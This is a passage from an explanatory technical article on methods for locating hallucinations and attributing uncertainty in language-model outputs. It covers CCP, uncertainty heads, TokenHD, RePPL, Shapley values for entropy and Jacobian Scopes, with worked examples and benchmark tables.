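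In pooled results from 698 human-labelled answers in MUCH and Mu-SHROOM, CCP still had a slightly higher AUROC than KTC. But KTC did better when a detector flagged only the claims it rated most suspicious. Up to the point where the flags had caught a fifth of the errors, KTC's average precision was 78 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for CCP. This comparison is more relevant than AUROC for an interface that shows just a few highlights. KTC also added only 5.6 per cent to the time needed to generate the answers.

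### What counts as the wrong words?

Benchmarks differ in the unit they label. Mu-SHROOM and RAGTruth mark spans of any length, HalluEntity marks short units of meaning, and MUCH marks claims. MUCH uses a simple program that starts a new claim at punctuation marks and function words. Splitting the answers this way takes 0.2 per cent of the time needed to generate them.

Dentan and colleagues argue in the MUCH paper that labels for single tokens would be arbitrary. If a model gives a wrong price of $1,699, the tokens may be "$", "1", "," and "699". The dollar sign and the comma could also appear in the correct price, so it isn't clear whether they are wrong. If the label covers the whole price, a detector that marks only "699" has found the error, but token-by-token scoring would count three misses.

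These choices make results from different benchmarks hard to compare. A detector can seem poor at localisation because it marks a slightly different stretch of text from the one the annotators chose, though the difference hardly matters to a reader who only wants to know which price to check.

### The first wrong token stands out

A wrong name or phrase usually consists of several tokens, and some of these tokens are easier to detect than others. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) studied this using RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied text, with the hallucinated spans labeled. Snel and Oh took answers from three Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B and recomputed the token probabilities with the model that had written each answer. Each model's answers contained between 1,395 and 1,953 hallucinated spans, with a median length of six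 to eight tokens.

They then grouped the hallucinated tokens by their position in the span and compared each group with tokens that were not hallucinated. For the first token of a span, entropy reached an AUROC close to 0.8 for all four models. For later tokens, AUROC was only slightly above 0.5, the level of random guessing.

This is likely because later tokens depend on the first. Asked for the first Carolingian king, a model might wrongly start to write "Clovis". It still has alternatives at the first token, "Cl", but after that the rest of the name is almost certain. The probabilities of the remaining tokens therefore reflect how "Clovis" is spelled, not whether the answer is true. Longer errors work similarly. After naming the wrong employer, a model can continue with details that are quite probable because they fit that employer.

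A heatmap that colours each token by its uncertainty may show where an error begins but not how far it extends. In a hallucinated phrase of seven tokens, the first token may be bright and the other six pale. A reader could easily take the pale tokens as confirmed, although they are just as wrong.

Averaging uncertainty scores over a phrase dilutes the signal from its first token, just as averaging over a whole answer does. Taking the highest score in the phrase preserves that signal, and the heatmap could then colour the whole name or claim. The colour would no longer show each token's uncertainty, but it would cover the text the reader has to check.

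The figure of 0.8 is also for the whole collection. When Snel and Oh computed AUROC separately for each answer, how well the first token could be detected varied widely. A heatmap with no bright token is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct. Snel and Oh also found that none of the signals they tested worked well at every position in a span, and they suggest that hidden states might help.

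### Training a detector to find the errors

CCP and Focus combine probabilities by rules that people designed. Uncertainty heads, from Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, learn the combination from labelled examples. An uncertainty head is a small network of about 10 million parameters that runs alongside a language model and doesn't change its answers. For each answer token, it receives two kinds of input:

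- the attention weights from that token to a few preceding tokens, for every attention head in every layer
- the logarithms of the highest token probabilities at that step

The head processes these inputs for the whole answer, along with a marker showing which tokens belong to the claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is a hallucination. For training, a language model wrote several thousand biographies, and GPT-4o split them into claims and labelled each one. The labels cost about $100 for each language model.

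Shelmanov and colleagues compared the methods by the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which summarises precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing has an expected PR-AUC equal to the share of claims that are wrong, so the guessing column is the baseline for each row of the table. The results are for Mistral 7B, with a head trained only on biographies.

| Subject of the text | Guessing | CCP | Uncertainty head |
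|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Movies | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The head beat CCP in every subject, including those absent from its training data. A head for Gemma 2 9B trained only on English biographies also beat CCP in Russian, Chinese and German. The head adds only about 5 per cent to the running time. However, GPT-4o labelled both the training texts and the test texts. If GPT-4o makes systematic mistakes, the head can learn them, and the test will then count them as correct.

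Hidden states, which most probes use, were less useful than attention and probabilities. On the validation biographies, a head with attention and probabilities reached a PR-AUC of 0.642, compared with 0.582 for one with only hidden states and 0.589 for one with all three. Shelmanov and colleagues think that hidden states contain so much detail about the subject matter that the head soon starts memorising its training examples. The attention signal was strongest for the token just before the current one, and only some attention heads carried it.

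Attention weights can be hard to obtain. Dentan and colleagues left Focus out of MUCH because fast implementations such as FlashAttention, which many systems use, don't return the weights. Uncertainty heads have the same problem. Shelmanov and colleagues also warn that uncertainty heads can't help when a model has learned false information in training and repeats it confidently.

A probe can also score every token as the model writes. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) shows these scores as yellow highlights, with stronger colour for higher scores. Its example from a medical benchmark hides scores below 0.25, and its mathematics example hides those below 0.30, so the amount of colour depends partly on the display cutoff.

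*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenHD, a separate language model of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that reads a question and an answer and gives each answer token a score between 0 and 1. It does not use the answering model's uncertainty. Its main target is faulty reasoning, such as a wrong step in a mathematical solution, which a model can generate with high probability.

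To create training data, Min and colleagues had four language models mark the wrong passages in mathematical solutions by GPT-4o-mini. They combined the marks, giving more weight to the models that agreed best with a small set of stronger labels. Few tokens are wrong, so a detector can do well in training by giving almost every token a low score. Min and colleagues therefore made the detector's errors on hallucinated tokens count for more.

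The test labels came from GPT-5 and o3. On answers with errors from Math-500, a set of mathematics problems, the smallest TokenHD model reached a token-level F1 of 63.6 per cent and the largest reached 64.6 per cent. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about fifty times the size of the smallest TokenHD, reached 55.1 per cent. On answers without errors, the largest TokenHD left 98.7 per cent of the tokens unmarked, and the smallest left 94.8 per cent.

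Performance fell when the task or the answering model changed. The table shows token-level F1, in per cent, for the largest TokenHD on answers with errors. Code-Elo and LiveCodeBench-Lite are collections of programming problems.

| Training data | Answers from | Math-500 | Code-Elo | LiveCodeBench-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths only | GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 49.4 | 41.3 |
| Maths only | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.4 | 22.4 | 27.6 |
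| Maths and code, both models | GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 73.6 | 70.2 |
| Maths and code, both models | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42.5 | 68.2 | 56.8 |

Adding code to the training data largely fixed the problem with code, but more varied data isn't always enough. Adding Gemini's mathematical solutions barely helped with Gemini's mathematics. The score for GPT-4o-mini's mathematics is therefore weak evidence of how well TokenHD would locate errors in a newer model's answers.

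TokenHD reads only text, so it also works with models whose providers don't release token probabilities. But its highlights show where a second model predicts an error, not what the answering model was uncertain about. Uncertainty heads use the answering model's own signals, but they output a learned estimate of whether a claim is false rather than a direct measure of uncertainty. CCP is easier to interpret. If it marks "1947", a developer can look up the alternatives and see, for example, that the model gave "1948" half as much probability.

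## How does RePPL assign uncertainty to the words of a question and its answer?

RePPL scores the words of both the question and the answer, whereas CCP, Focus and uncertainty heads score only the answer. Huang and colleagues built it around two points at which uncertainty can enter. The first is what they call semantic propagation, in which attention gradually combines the meanings of individual tokens as text passes through the layers. The second is each step of the answer, when the model picks one token and discards the alternatives.

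RePPL has one component for the question and another for the answer. InnerPPL measures how much the model's attention to each input token changes when it answers the same question several times. OuterPPL measures how improbable the tokens of the main answer were. The final score is essentially the product of the two. "PPL" stands for perplexity, which RePPL computes without the exponential.

The detector judges the main answer, which the model generates by greedy decoding. The model also samples $N$ more answers to each question, ten in the paper's experiments.

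### InnerPPL: how attention to the question varies

For every answer, each attention head's weights form a map, a square table with one row for each position in the input and the answer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every answer comes with 1,024 maps. InnerPPL condenses them in three steps:

1. Average the maps over all heads and layers, which gives one table $R_n$ for sampled answer $n$.
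2. Keep only the entries that show attention from the answer to the input.
3. Average these entries over the rows, which gives each input token $i$ a single number, its mean contribution to the answer.

As a formula, the contribution is

$$c_{n,i}=\frac{1}{T_n-T_0+1}\sum_{t=T_0}^{T_n}R_n(t,i)$$

where $T_0$ is the number of input tokens and $T_n$ is the number of tokens in the input and the sampled answer together. The sum starts at the last input token because the model predicts the first answer token from that position.

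Each input token now has $N$ contributions, one per sample. RePPL measures their spread by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

$$r_i=\frac{\mathrm{std}(c_{1,i},\dots,c_{N,i})}{\mathrm{mean}(c_{1,i},\dots,c_{N,i})}$$

Dividing by the mean allows comparison between tokens that receive very different amounts of attention. A name that contributes 0.1 in one sample and 0.3 in another gets an $r$ of 0.5, and so does a comma that contributes 0.001 and 0.003. The drawback is that a token the model barely attends to can still get a high score.

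RePPL then converts $r_i$ to a "pseudo-confidence" between 0 and 1 and averages the negative logarithms over the input:

$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{1+r_i^{\alpha}},\qquad \text{InnerPPL}=-\frac{1}{T_0}\sum_{i=1}^{T_0}\ln\hat p_i$$

The exponent $\alpha$ controls the contrast between tokens. An $r$ of 0.4 becomes 0.16 when $\alpha$ is 2 and 0.63 when $\alpha$ is 0.5. With the default of 1, each token's score is $\ln(1+r_i)$.

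The pseudo-confidence has the form of a probability, but nothing in the method ensures that a value of 0.7 corresponds to being right 70 per cent of the time. With ten samples and $\alpha=1$, it can't fall below 0.25, because the coefficient of variation is at most 3, which it reaches when a token contributes to only one of the samples.

Averaging dilutes the signal in the input, as it does in the answer. In a prompt of 200 tokens, a single token with the maximum score of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, raises InnerPPL by only 0.007. A user can still see the token's score, but the detector may not raise a flag.

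### OuterPPL: how improbable the answer was

OuterPPL adds up the negative log-probabilities of the greedy answer's tokens. Ordinary perplexity would divide the sum by the number of tokens in that answer, $S_g$. OuterPPL divides by $\bar S$, the average length of the sampled answers:

$$\text{OuterPPL}=-\frac{1}{\bar S}\sum_{g=1}^{S_g}\ln p_g$$

This is the same as multiplying the usual average by $S_g/\bar S$. Huang and colleagues chose the divisor after comparing answer lengths on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The model's greedy answer tended to be shorter than its sampled answers when it was right, and about the same length when it hallucinated. Dividing by the sampled length therefore lowers the scores of correct answers and leaves those of hallucinated answers roughly unchanged.

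The pattern comes from one dataset of short answers, and the models were instructed in the system prompt to avoid full sentences, so it could easily fail elsewhere. Suppose a model's greedy answer is a wrong one-word name, while several of its samples explain at length how little is known about the subject. Those long samples are a warning sign, but they lower OuterPPL. Even in the paper's own tests, the new divisor improved AUROC by only 0.001 to 0.014 on Qwen2.5 7B. It doesn't change which answer tokens look most doubtful, because it rescales them all equally.

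### Combining the two

The final score is

$$\text{RePPL}=-(\text{InnerPPL}+\varepsilon)\times\text{OuterPPL}$$

The minus sign makes this a confidence score, which falls further below zero as the model becomes more uncertain. A developer has to drop the sign to use it like the other uncertainty scores, where higher means more suspect.

Multiplying the two components is more practical than adding them because it doesn't require a weight to balance their different typical sizes. The larger component could dominate an unweighted sum, whereas doubling either component doubles the product.

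The constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the product above zero when InnerPPL is zero but the answer's tokens are improbable. Huang and colleagues recommend a value between a tenth and a fifth of the average InnerPPL, and use 0.005 by default. This implies an average InnerPPL of roughly 0.025 to 0.05, so an input token's contribution typically varies by only about 3 to 5 per cent between samples. Averaging over a thousand maps and every answer token probably smooths out most of the variation.

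OuterPPL has no such constant. If a two-token answer has a probability of 0.999 at each token and the samples are equally long, OuterPPL is 0.001. Even the highest possible InnerPPL would then give a product of only 0.0014.

### A worked example

Suppose we sample three answers to an input with only two tokens, A and B. Attention that doesn't go to A or B goes to the answer's own tokens. The table uses the population standard deviation and $\alpha=1$.

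| Input token | Contribution in each sample | Mean | $r$ | Pseudo-confidence | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.342 |

InnerPPL is the average of the two token scores, or about 0.171.

The greedy answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. Their negative logarithms are 0.105 and 0.223, which add up to 0.329. If the sampled answers have an average length of 4 tokens, OuterPPL is 0.329 / 4, or about 0.082. The product is

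$$(0.171+0.005)\times 0.082\approx 0.0145$$

and RePPL is −0.0145. If the sampled answers average only 2 tokens, OuterPPL equals the ordinary average of 0.164, and the product doubles to about 0.029.

A heatmap of this example would leave A blank and colour B, although A received more attention on average. It would also colour the second answer token more strongly than the first. A high score on an input token means that the model used it unevenly across the samples, not necessarily that the token was important.

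The choice of standard deviation formula matters with so few samples. The sample version, which divides by $N-1$, would give B an $r$ of 0.5 and raise the product to about 0.017. Developers should check which version produced a threshold before reusing it.

### What makes attention vary

A model's attention weights depend only on the tokens it processes, so two sampled answers with the same tokens have the same attention maps, apart from tiny rounding differences. InnerPPL can therefore be above zero only if the sampled answers differ. When all ten are identical, every input token scores 0 and the product is 0.005 times OuterPPL.

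This limits what RePPL can add for confident hallucinations. If a model gives the same wrong name in the same words ten times, RePPL colours none of the question. InnerPPL also overlaps with token probability, because a greedy answer with a total probability of 0.9 appears in about nine of ten samples. A single different sample can still have a visible effect. If a token contributes 0.2 to nine answers and 0.1 to the tenth, its $r$ is 0.16, several times the typical value implied by the default $\varepsilon$.

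Huang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and restricted each step to the 50 most probable tokens. In their tests, more random sampling gave slightly better detection.

Answers can also differ only in phrasing, and the tokens of a full sentence attend to the question differently from those of a one-word answer. Unlike semantic entropy, InnerPPL does not group answers by meaning. In the experiments, an instruction to avoid full sentences kept differences in phrasing small, but a chatbot without that instruction would vary its phrasing more.

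Answer length also affects $r$, because step 3 removes only part of its effect. Huang and colleagues say that step 3 removes the effect by giving every sample one number per input token, however long the answer is. But later tokens in a longer answer can attend to earlier answer tokens, which leaves less attention for the question. Suppose two samples use the question in the same proportions, but the longer one has 10 per cent less attention left for it. Every input token then gets an $r$ of about 0.05, which is as high as the typical value, because of the difference in length rather than anything about a particular word.

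### What the user sees

RePPL's heatmap shades each prompt token by $-\ln\hat p_i$ and each answer token by $-\ln p_g$. The colour range is the same across examples, so a user can compare one question with another.

For the question "Who owns Perplexity?", token probabilities would assign little uncertainty to the false name "Jascha Stoever". RePPL also assigns uncertainty to the words of the question, which can indicate the error, and the combined score correctly flags the answer as a hallucination.

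A dark shade on "Perplexity" would mean that the model's attention to that word varied between samples. The reader would still have to work out why, for example whether the model knows too little about the company or sometimes takes the word for the statistical measure. The shading also describes the ten sampled answers rather than the greedy answer the reader sees, because InnerPPL does not use the greedy answer's attention map.

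Besides the question, the prompt in these experiments included an 18-word system instruction, while a question such as "Who owns Perplexity?" has only three words. The published heatmaps for questions with a passage also show two dates. All of these tokens count towards InnerPPL, so for short questions most of the average comes from text that is the same in every prompt.

Huang and colleagues hide special tokens, such as the markers that open the user's turn, to make the heatmaps easier to read. According to *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), special tokens and the first token often receive a huge share of the attention, regardless of their meaning. Hiding special tokens therefore leaves out some of the positions that the model attends to most.

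Comparing shades between the question and the answer is risky. An answer token with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69, while a typical input token scores around 0.04, so an input token can be exceptionally unstable and still score lower than an ordinary answer token. Huang and colleagues concede that their heatmaps "do not fully accord with human cognition", meaning that the darkly shaded words are not always the ones a person would pick.

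### Three ways to pool attention

Averaging is only one way to condense the attention maps. Huang and colleagues compared three:

- AvgPool averages each weight over all heads and layers: $R=\mathrm{Avg}_l(\mathrm{Avg}_h(A))$.
- MaxPool takes the largest weight that any head in any layer assigns: $R=\mathrm{Max}_l(\mathrm{Max}_h(A))$.
- RollPool follows attention from layer to layer, using a method called attention rollout.

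MaxPool is sensitive to single heads. If one head out of 1,024 puts a weight of 0.9 on a comma, MaxPool outputs 0.9 for the comma, even if every other head gives it almost no weight.

Another weakness of AvgPool is that it credits attention to a position entirely to the token there. In the upper layers, the hidden state at that position also contains information from earlier tokens. When the model answers "Who owns Perplexity?", for example, the hidden state at the question mark may hold much of what the model has gathered about "Perplexity", but AvgPool credits attention to that position only to the question mark. This may be one reason some heatmaps look odd to people.

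Rollout was designed for this problem. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, treat the layers as a network of paths. Each layer adds its attention update to the existing hidden state, so part of a token's information simply stays where it is. To represent this residual connection, they mix the head-averaged attention matrix $W_l$ with the identity matrix $I$, which sends each position to itself, and then multiply the layers together:

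$$A_l=\tfrac12 W_l+\tfrac12 I,\qquad \tilde A_l=A_l\tilde A_{l-1}$$

Suppose a model has two layers. In the upper layer, an answer token attends to the question mark with weight 0.6, and in the lower layer, the question mark attends to "Perplexity" with weight 0.5. After halving, the weights are 0.3 and 0.25, so this path contributes 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 from "Perplexity" to the answer token. Rollout adds up the contributions of all such paths.

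Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural. As a reference, they replaced each input word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured how much the probability of the correct verb form changed. Raw attention in the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.29 with this measure, and rollout had 0.71.

Abnar and Zuidema's model could attend in both directions, though, whereas chatbots can attend only to earlier tokens. They warned that in models that attend only to earlier tokens, rollout would favour the first tokens of the input without a correction. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) later proved that as the number of layers grows, the influence calculated from attention alone converges exponentially on the first token.

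Adding a fixed half for the residual connection doesn't fix this. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) compared rollout with each position's influence on the output, measured using gradients. They defined the mismatch as the average distance that rollout's weight would have to move to match the measured influence, as a share of the text's length. For Qwen2.5 7B, the mismatch was 0.59 with the fixed half and 0.12 when they estimated the mix of attention and residual connection separately for each layer. *AtMan* (2023) also reports poor results with rollout on a generative model. On SQuAD, rollout's mean average precision was 23.1 per cent, compared with 73.7 per cent for a method that suppresses attention to each token and observes the effect.

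RollPool uses a variant of this method:

$$R^{(l)}=R^{(l-1)}+R^{(l-1)}\bar A_l,\qquad \bar A_l=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Norm}_{\text{row}}(\mathrm{Avg}_h(A_l)-I)+\tfrac12 I$$

The formula starts from $R^{(0)}=I$, and $\mathrm{Norm}_{\text{row}}$ rescales each row. As printed, it multiplies the layers in the opposite order from Abnar and Zuidema's formula. This may be a misprint, but if the code uses that order too, RollPool does not trace the real paths through the model.

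AvgPool detected hallucinations best in every comparison, which Huang and colleagues call unexpected. It also needs the least computation, so they use it as the default. Rollout's preference for early tokens may have worsened RollPool's results, but it can't be the whole explanation, because InnerPPL divides by the mean, which cancels any bias that stays constant across samples.

Rollout is not always worse for detection. Hajji and colleagues tested it in RAUQ, a method that uses attention to carry confidence forward from one answer token to the next. With Llama 3.1 8B, RAUQ's AUROC over all their datasets was 0.794 with one selected head per layer and 0.801 with either the average over heads or rollout.

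These comparisons test how accurately the pooling methods flag hallucinations. They don't show which method assigns the uncertainty to the right words. All three methods also share a limitation. Attention weights show where a model moves information from, but later layers may ignore that information. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* describes this as a difference between routing and influence.

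### Requirements and running time

RePPL needs no labelled examples or training, but it needs the model's attention maps. In the Hugging Face library, which Huang and colleagues used, getting these maps requires loading the model with the "eager" attention code, a slower version that returns the attention weights. For a 500-token prompt, storing 1,024 full maps in 32-bit precision takes about 1 gigabyte of memory per sampled answer. Keeping only the rows that InnerPPL uses could save most of this memory.

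Huang and colleagues timed RePPL against three other methods that use ten sampled answers. One of them, length-normalised predictive entropy (LNPE), averages the negative log-probability over the tokens of each sample and then over the samples. The table shows how many seconds each method took for 100 questions with Llama 3.1 8B on two RTX 4090 graphics cards.

| Method | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
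| EigenScore | 65 | 205 |
| LNPE | 66 | 205 |
| RePPL | 74 | 260 |
| Semantic entropy | 110 | 232 |

RePPL took 14 per cent longer than EigenScore on TriviaQA and 27 per cent longer on SQuAD. The gap is probably larger on SQuAD because its questions come with a passage, and the size of an attention map grows with the square of the text's length. Semantic entropy was slower than RePPL on TriviaQA in the paper's timings, although the paper describes RePPL as slightly slower than all three alternatives.

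Generating the samples takes most of the time, so RePPL adds little time only if a system already samples several answers. Methods such as RAUQ work from a single answer, and Hajji and colleagues estimate that they need about a tenth of the computation of semantic entropy or EigenScore.

If a provider returns token probabilities but no attention maps, a developer can still calculate OuterPPL and shade the answer, but not the question.

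## What other methods trace a model's uncertainty back to its input?

RePPL assigns uncertainty to the words of a question by measuring how much the model's attention to them varies. Other methods use entropy, gradients or the probabilities of altered prompts. Researchers had the idea of explaining uncertainty before they applied it to language models.

Most attribution methods explain a model's prediction, but explaining the uncertainty of that prediction can give a very different result. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara et al., 2023) gives a simple example. A model predicts $Y$ from two inputs, $X$ and $Z$, where $Y$ has mean $X$ and standard deviation $Z$. An explanation of the prediction gives all the credit to $X$ and none to $Z$, although only $Z$ determines how far off the prediction is likely to be.

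### Shapley values for entropy

A Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a group's result among its members. Watson and colleagues used it to divide entropy among the inputs of a model. For text, the inputs would be tokens. The rule takes every subset of the other tokens, measures how much the entropy changes when token $j$ joins that subset, and averages the changes:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[H(Y\mid x_{S\cup\{j\}})-H(Y\mid x_S)\bigr]$$

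Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ tokens, $S$ is a subset without token $j$, and $H(Y\mid x_S)$ is the entropy of the answer when only the tokens in $S$ are known. The fraction gives every order of adding the tokens equal weight.

Suppose a question about a year has only two informative tokens, "Einstein" and "Mars", with these made-up entropies over the possible years:

| Known tokens | Entropy (nats) |
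|---|---|
| Neither | 3.0 |
| "Einstein" | 1.2 |
| "Mars" | 3.2 |
| Both | 2.0 |

Adding "Einstein" lowers the entropy by 1.8 if "Mars" is absent and by 1.2 if it is present, so its Shapley value is the average, −1.5. Adding "Mars" raises the entropy by 0.2 if "Einstein" is absent and by 0.8 if it is present, which averages to +0.5. The two values add up to −1.0, the total change in entropy when both tokens are added. A heatmap of these values would show that "Einstein" reduces the model's uncertainty and "Mars" increases it.

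The values add up to the change in entropy from 3.0 to 2.0 nats, not to the 2.0 nats that remain. If a model has learned too little about a person, the words of the question may each lower the entropy somewhat but still leave it high. All the values would then be negative, and none would explain why the entropy is still high.

The computation required doubles with each added token. A 20-token question has more than a million subsets, so in practice the values have to be approximated.

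How a model should handle a missing token is also unclear. One approach is to fill the gap with each possible value and average the resulting entropies, but Watson and colleagues prove that this average differs from the entropy without the token. Suppose the missing token is one of two equally likely names, and the model is certain of a different answer for each. The average entropy is 0. But without the name, both answers are equally likely, and the entropy is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. Another approach is to train a separate uncertainty estimator for each subset, but Watson and colleagues consider this impractical for large datasets or complex models.

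With an ensemble of models, the method can also explain different kinds of uncertainty separately. The average of the models' entropies represents noise in the data, and the rest of the total uncertainty comes from disagreement between the models. The paper applies its explanations to selecting features, choosing which examples to label, and detecting when new data differ from the training data.

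### Disagreement between models

Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, measure uncertainty as the variance of predictions from several neural networks. They explain each network's prediction with an existing attribution method, then compute the covariance of the explanations.

Suppose two networks both output 3. The first attributes 2 to feature A and 1 to feature B, and the second attributes 0 to A and 3 to B. The networks disagree about both features, so each feature has a variance of 1. These disagreements cancel out because the covariance between A and B is −1 and counts twice. The total variance is therefore 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, as it should be for two identical outputs. The "second-order effects" of the title are these variances and covariances.

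A heatmap shows only one value per feature. One option is to ignore the pairs, which gives A and B a value of 1 each even though the networks' outputs agree. The other is to split each pair's contribution equally between its two features, which gives both a value of 0. InnerPPL resembles the first option because it scores each token's variation separately.

This method needs only one ordinary explanation per network, but running several large language models for every answer would take a lot of computation. Bley and colleagues tested it on numerical predictions about subjects such as housing and wine quality. They report that it was substantially more faithful than ordinary attribution methods applied directly to the variance.

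### Jacobian Scopes

Gradients require neither subsets nor an ensemble. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, use them to measure how much the model's final hidden state $y$ would move if the vector of an input token changed slightly. For each input token $t$, these sensitivities form a matrix $J_t$, called the Jacobian. The method then keeps only the movement along a chosen direction $v$:

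$$\text{Influence}_t=\lVert v^\top J_t\rVert_2$$

The choice of direction determines what the score explains:

- Semantic Scope uses the direction that belongs to one candidate token, and explains how strongly the model favours that token.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small movement changes the next-token distribution the most.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$ itself, and explains how sharply peaked the distribution is.

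Temperature Scope works because of how a model computes its probabilities. It multiplies $y$ by a matrix $W$ to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. With $\hat y$ as the direction of $y$ and $\lVert y\rVert$ as its length, the logits are

$$z=Wy=\lVert y\rVert\,(W\hat y)$$

Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, whose entries in $W\hat y$ are 0.2 and 0.1. If $y$ has length 10, the logits are 2 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. If the length doubles, the logits become 4 and 2, and the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12. The same token is still more likely, but the entropy falls from 0.58 to 0.37 nats.

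Liu and colleagues show that entropy always falls as $y$ gets longer if the direction of $y$ stays the same and the logits are not all equal. Under these conditions, ranking input tokens by their effect on the length of $y$ is the same as ranking them by their effect on entropy.

In a real model, input tokens also change the direction of $y$. A token that turns a clear favourite into a tie could raise the entropy a lot without getting a high Temperature score. The score also has no sign, so unlike the Shapley values for "Einstein" and "Mars", it can't distinguish a token that makes the model more certain from one that makes it less certain.

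The researchers tested the method on six models and two datasets, with 1,000 passages from each dataset. LAMBADA contains stories whose last word is hard to predict without the whole passage. IWSLT2017 contains German texts with English translations. For each passage, they blanked out the 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens with the highest scores and measured how much the log-probability of the correct final word changed. A larger drop means the method better identified the tokens the prediction depended on.

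The table shows the average changes. "Older method" is the better of two established gradient methods, Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients.

| Model | LAMBADA: random tokens | LAMBADA: older method | LAMBADA: Temperature Scope | Translation: random tokens | Translation: older method | Translation: Temperature Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.26 | −1.28 | −1.32 | −0.30 | −1.04 | −1.09 |
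| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.23 | −1.12 | −1.17 | −0.19 | −0.77 | −0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.35 | −1.72 | −1.86 | −0.25 | −1.36 | −1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.29 | −1.39 | −1.55 | −0.20 | −1.12 | −1.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.42 | −1.56 | −1.66 | −0.41 | −1.36 | −1.29 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.29 | −1.70 | −1.78 | −0.18 | −1.34 | −0.99 |

A change of −1.32 makes the correct word roughly a quarter as likely as before. Temperature Scope beat the older methods with all six models on LAMBADA, usually by a small margin, but with only three on translation. The paper mainly claims a significant advantage in 10 of 12 comparisons, counting whichever Scope did best in each. The researchers picked the winning Scope using the same passages they tested it on, which favours their method.

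The result also depends on how tokens are removed. With padding tokens instead of blanks, a Scope came first or tied for first in all 12 comparisons. But for Gemma 3 1B on translation, removing the tokens chosen by Temperature Scope lowered the log-probability by 1.04, compared with 0.85 for random tokens, so the highlights there were only slightly better than chance.

None of these tests concerns hallucination, which Liu and colleagues mention only as a subject for future work. The tests also don't measure uncertainty. Removing a token can make the correct word less likely while making the model more certain of a wrong one, and this would still count as a success. The results therefore show that Temperature Scope finds tokens that matter to the prediction, but not that these tokens control the model's confidence.

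The paper recommends Temperature Scope for number series and Fisher Scope for text with several good continuations. In one experiment, Llama continued a random series that had just dropped. Temperature Scope highlighted a similar drop much earlier in the series, although the resemblance was a coincidence. Such a highlight could help a developer notice that a model is relying on a meaningless pattern.

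Jacobian Scopes need access to the model's weights, but they take little compute. In one example, the gradient computation took 0.027 seconds on an RTX A4000 graphics card, compared with 0.069 seconds for the model's forward pass. Each gradient computation explains a single next-token distribution, so explaining a whole answer takes one per answer token.

### Probabilistic Attribution

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, need no gradients or attention weights, only the model's probabilities. They compare the probability of a response $r$ given the full prompt $p$ with its probability when the token at position $i$ is unknown:

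$$A_i=\ln\frac{P(r\mid p)}{P(r\mid p_{-i})}$$

To compute the denominator, they put every token $v$ of the vocabulary in position $i$ and average the probability of the response, weighting each replacement by how well it fits the rest of the prompt:

$$P(r\mid p_{-i})=\sum_v P(v\mid p_{-i})\,P(r\mid p\text{ with }v\text{ at }i)$$

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the model gives the response "Paris" a probability of 0.9. The only words that fit in the position of "France" are "France" and "Spain", with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. With "Spain" in the prompt, the probability of "Paris" is 0.01. The weighted average probability of "Paris" is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.366, so the score of "France" is $\ln(0.9/0.366)$, or about 0.90.

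A language model predicts a token only from the tokens before it, so the method uses Bayes' rule to compute the weights. A replacement gets a high weight if it is likely after the preceding words and also makes the following words likely.

The original token is one of the replacements, which limits the score. If the rest of the prompt gives "France" a weight of 0.99, the average is at least 0.99 times the original probability, so the score is at most about 0.01. Even if the answer depends entirely on a name, a name that appears twice in the prompt could therefore get low scores in both places, because each occurrence makes the other easy to guess.

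The score explains why a particular response was likely, not why the model was uncertain. A positive score means the token made the response more likely than the average replacement would have, and a negative score means the opposite. The paper also computes an entropy for each prompt position, but this measures how many other tokens would have fitted there, not how uncertain the model was about its answer.

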